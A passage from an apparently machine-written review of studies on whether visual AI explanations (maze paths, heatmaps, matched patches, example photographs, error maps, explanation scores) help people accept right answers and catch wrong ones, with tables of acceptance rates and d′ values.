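Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of their three wrong exits, though 0 out of 45 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The design also assumes software that can tell where the AI went wrong, and such software could reject the answer itself.

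### Why a path is easier to check than a patch

When an AI draws a path through a maze, the path is both its reasoning and the evidence for its answer. Anyone can check whether each step crosses a wall, and if none does, the exit must be right.

A heatmap over a bird's throat doesn't by itself prove that the model named the right species. The viewer still has to know whether a red throat separates that species from similar birds, just as someone shown a box around a mole has to know what to look for. The heatmap doesn't provide that knowledge, so checking the answer takes about as much effort as identifying the bird oneself.

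The mazes were also unusually favourable because the simulated AI's path always matched its answer. Region citations often don't match the answer, since a vision-language model can read a page correctly but box the wrong part. People had also practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes.

One way to supply the missing knowledge is to show the viewer what the named species looks like and which parts to compare.

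### Matching parts of the picture to examples

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare a new picture with training photographs. The one that helped people most on birds first finds the 50 photographs that most resemble the new picture overall. It then cuts the new picture into 49 patches, finds the counterpart of each patch in every photograph, and ranks the photographs by how well the five best pairs of important patches match. Its answer is the most common species among the top 20. People see up to five photographs of that species, with boxes linking the matched patches. These boxes show comparisons that the classifier used, unlike the boxes that a vision-language model writes.

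The test had the same accept-or-reject format as the dog-breed experiment. Each group had about 60 lay people, who each judged 30 labels, half of them wrong on average. They judged the labels after seeing six sample photographs of the named species. The table gives the results for birds. Some of the shares and all values of $d'$ and $c$ were calculated from the published averages.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Right answers accepted | Detection rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
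|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 41% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Similar photographs, ranked by overall resemblance | 96% | 33% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Similar photographs, ranked by matching patches | 93% | 39% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| The same photographs with the matching patches boxed | 86% | 53% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

The last two rows give the most controlled comparison because they use the same classifier and photographs. With the boxes, people caught considerably more errors and were more accurate overall (69.7% against 65.7%), but $d'$ didn't change. The boxes made people more willing to reject any answer, so they also rejected more right answers.

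That trade is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong. On the full set of bird pictures, this classifier was right about 83% of the time. If people behaved the same way with that mix, their accuracy would be about 80.5% with the boxes and 83.5% without them. Accepting every answer would give 83% accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have been more cautious because some boxes landed on background or uninformative patches, making them doubt the answer. People also rejected correct answers when the decisive feature, such as a field sparrow's belly stripes, was hidden. They could have reacted in either way without verifying the species.

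Matched patches also misled people. A classifier of this type labelled a tow truck "cab". All six people who saw only that label rejected it, but three of the six who also saw similar photographs, some with boxes and some without, accepted it. The boxes also made little difference when species looked nearly identical. People accepted the wrong label "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike 20 times with the boxes and 19 times without.

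On everyday objects, the group without explanations was the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for the group shown the boxes. Those two groups judged answers from different classifiers, so the boxes may not have caused the gap. When the classifier was the same, showing the boxes made no significant difference.

Patch matching also adds a lot of computing time. For 1,000 bird pictures, an ordinary network took about 9 seconds in total, while the patch matching alone took nearly two hours, or about 7 seconds per picture.

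A more promising arrangement is to accept the software's high-confidence answers and have people check only the rest, where errors are much more common and extra caution is useful. On birds, the software and people shown boxed patches together reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the software alone. On everyday objects, the gain was about 2.5 points, but it was the same when people saw no explanation, so most of it came from choosing which cases to send to people.

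### Examples in place of highlights

Example photographs alone might be better than highlights if the viewer mainly lacks knowledge of the class. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people identified 12 birds using reference photographs. They answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the birds, and could change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw one of three explanations: a heatmap on the bird, the two most similar training photographs, or those two photographs with heatmaps.

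The table covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. A right answer counts as lost if the person started with it and then abandoned it after wrong advice.

| Explanation | Adopted the AI's right answer | Lost their own right answer | Accuracy before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 11% | 59.7% → 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33% | 16% | 61.4% → 65.5% |
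| Examples | 49% | 21% | 58.1% → 65.4% |
| Examples with heatmaps | 50% | 27% | 57.8% → 63.4% |

Examples made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw examples, with or without heatmaps, adopted right advice significantly more often than people who saw only a heatmap on the bird, and gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. The heatmap-only group didn't differ significantly from the group without explanations on either measure. Treating the two columns as $H$ and $F$ gives a $d'$ of about 1.0 without explanations and between 0.5 and 0.8 with them. The differences in $d'$ are uncertain, partly because people with no relevant cases were counted as 50% and because everyone judged the same five wrong suggestions.

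In a second part, the same people had to guess which species the AI had suggested for four new birds. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people with examples scored about 34 points higher than people with heatmaps. The examples thus conveyed the AI's choice well, but when people had to decide whether to follow that choice, the same kind of explanation led them to give fewer right answers. Casolin and colleagues conclude that good examples can deceive, because a wrong suggestion seems well founded when two similar-looking birds appear beside it.

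### Letting people steer the model

People who suspect that a model used the wrong part of an image could check by making it use a different part. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) added this control to the patch-matching bird classifier. People could choose which of the 49 patches it used, then see its new answer and matches. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used patches from the body, but identified it correctly when a person added the beak.

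The 18 participants were machine learning experts, mostly graduate students. They accepted or rejected the classifier's original answer in 1,400 decisions, 560 with fixed matches and 840 with the control.

Letting participants change the patches made almost no difference. They accepted 85.2% of right answers and detected 60.1% of wrong ones with fixed matches, compared with 86.8% and 59.4% when they could change the patches. They made about two changes per decision, which gave them about two more answers and sets of matches to look through.

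Participants' verdicts depended on how the classifier responded after a change. They rejected a wrong answer 53% of the time when the classifier kept it, 62% when it switched to another wrong answer, and 65% when it switched to the right one. They also accepted fewer right answers that changed (75%) than right answers that didn't (91%). Participants apparently took a stable answer as a sign of a right one, but a classifier that confuses two similar species may well do so whichever part of the image it uses.

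Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct because the birds were mostly large and clearly visible. Steering might be more useful in cluttered scenes, where a model can easily look at the wrong object.

Alipour and colleagues got more encouraging results in an earlier experiment. One of their 15-person groups predicted whether a visual question answering model would be right, redrew its attention map to try to change its answer, and predicted again. The second predictions were substantially better. Part of the gain could have come from having a second try, and people were predicting the model's success, not deciding whether to accept an answer they could see.

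### Marking where the model is likely to fail

An ordinary attention map often marks the right place even when the answer is wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, compared a visual question answering model's attention maps with the places people looked at to answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so the maps were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

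Ray and colleagues therefore added an error map, which marks areas likely to cause a mistake. They trained a second network on the picture, the question and the model's internal signals to predict whether the model would fail, then applied Grad-CAM to that prediction. If someone asks what kind of truck a picture shows and the error map highlights the truck, the model has probably found the truck but may misidentify it.

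Online workers saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Some saw no maps, some saw an ordinary attention map, and two groups saw an error map with an improved attention map. One group's improved map came from the part of the model whose attention best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other's came from training on human attention. The $d'$ values come from the published averages.

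| What workers saw | Right answers they expected to be right | Wrong answers they expected to be wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 49.3% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary attention map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 0.33 |
| Error map and best-separating attention map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 0.51 |
| Error map and human-like attention map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 0.52 |

With the best-separating map, workers were 11 points better at anticipating failures but 4.5 points worse at anticipating successes. With the human-like map, they were about 6 points better on failures and no worse on successes, which was true of few other designs. Ray and colleagues announce an expected gain of 30%, but their overall accuracy rose only from 57.2% to about 60%.

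The second network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so workers who followed its forecast would have done better than workers who interpreted its maps. Ray and colleagues also tried a contrived map that showed a neat blob in the centre when the network predicted success and random noise when it predicted failure. This map scored far higher than the real maps on their automatic measure of helpfulness. Much of the value of an error map may therefore come from warning people that the model is likely to fail, and a single number could give that warning more clearly.

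### Scoring the explanation

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested such numbers for vision-language models. They score the model's written explanation in two ways. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and a vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For contrastiveness, software removes the candidate answers from the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one. The score is

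$$S = \frac{P(\text{explanation supports the model's answer})}{\sum_{a} P(\text{explanation supports answer } a)}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate answers, including the model's own. In one example, a model asked for the time of day in a photograph answered "noon" and cited a clock and the shadows. It didn't say what time the clock showed, so the explanation fitted "afternoon" nearly as well, and its contrastiveness was only 0.57.

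Thirty people per group judged whether a model's answers were right, using the question, the answer and the explanation. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, also showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points. Under-reliance also fell, by 5.3 points, so the extra caution didn't lead people to reject more right answers.

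However, participants never saw the pictures, because He and colleagues had in mind people who can't see what the model sees, such as blind users. The experiment therefore measures whether people follow a useful score, not whether they check evidence. When He and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as general "AI confidence", people did about equally well. The analysis also left out every "unsure" response, so some of the gain could come from people choosing "unsure" on different questions.

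Sighted users could still use scores to choose which answers to check. That would raise the share of errors among the answers they examine, as in the bird experiment where people did not review the answers the software was confident about.

### Rival answers and judging first

Contrastiveness is a measure for text, and its counterpart in a picture would be a highlight for a rival answer. If a model labels a bird "loggerhead shrike", the interface could also mark the evidence for "great grey shrike" so the viewer can compare the two. The closest test with images is the four-way choice in *HIVE*, where people saw a separate heatmap for each candidate. When the model was wrong, they chose the right bird about as often as chance, so plain heatmaps for rival answers don't seem to be enough. They show where the evidence for each candidate is, but not which feature distinguishes the candidates.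 A design that boxes the distinguishing feature in sample photographs of both species would come closer to the maze path, since the viewer would only have to compare that feature across three pictures.

An interface can also ask people for their own answer before showing the model's, so that a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people who saw no explanation kept 89% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. But every group answered first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped. Several of the medical studies also asked everyone for a first judgement. In the one that showed heatmaps before the verdict, some readers still dropped injuries they had already found.

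Judging first also removes the advantage that Fok and Weld's principle depends on, because verification can't take less effort than redoing the task if people have to do the whole task before seeing the answer. That may be acceptable for a mammogram, but it defeats the purpose of a tool that reads hundreds of invoices.

Other interfaces force people to slow down, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with photographs of food in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also led people to accept fewer right answers. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard for a company to keep such a feature in a product that people can stop using.
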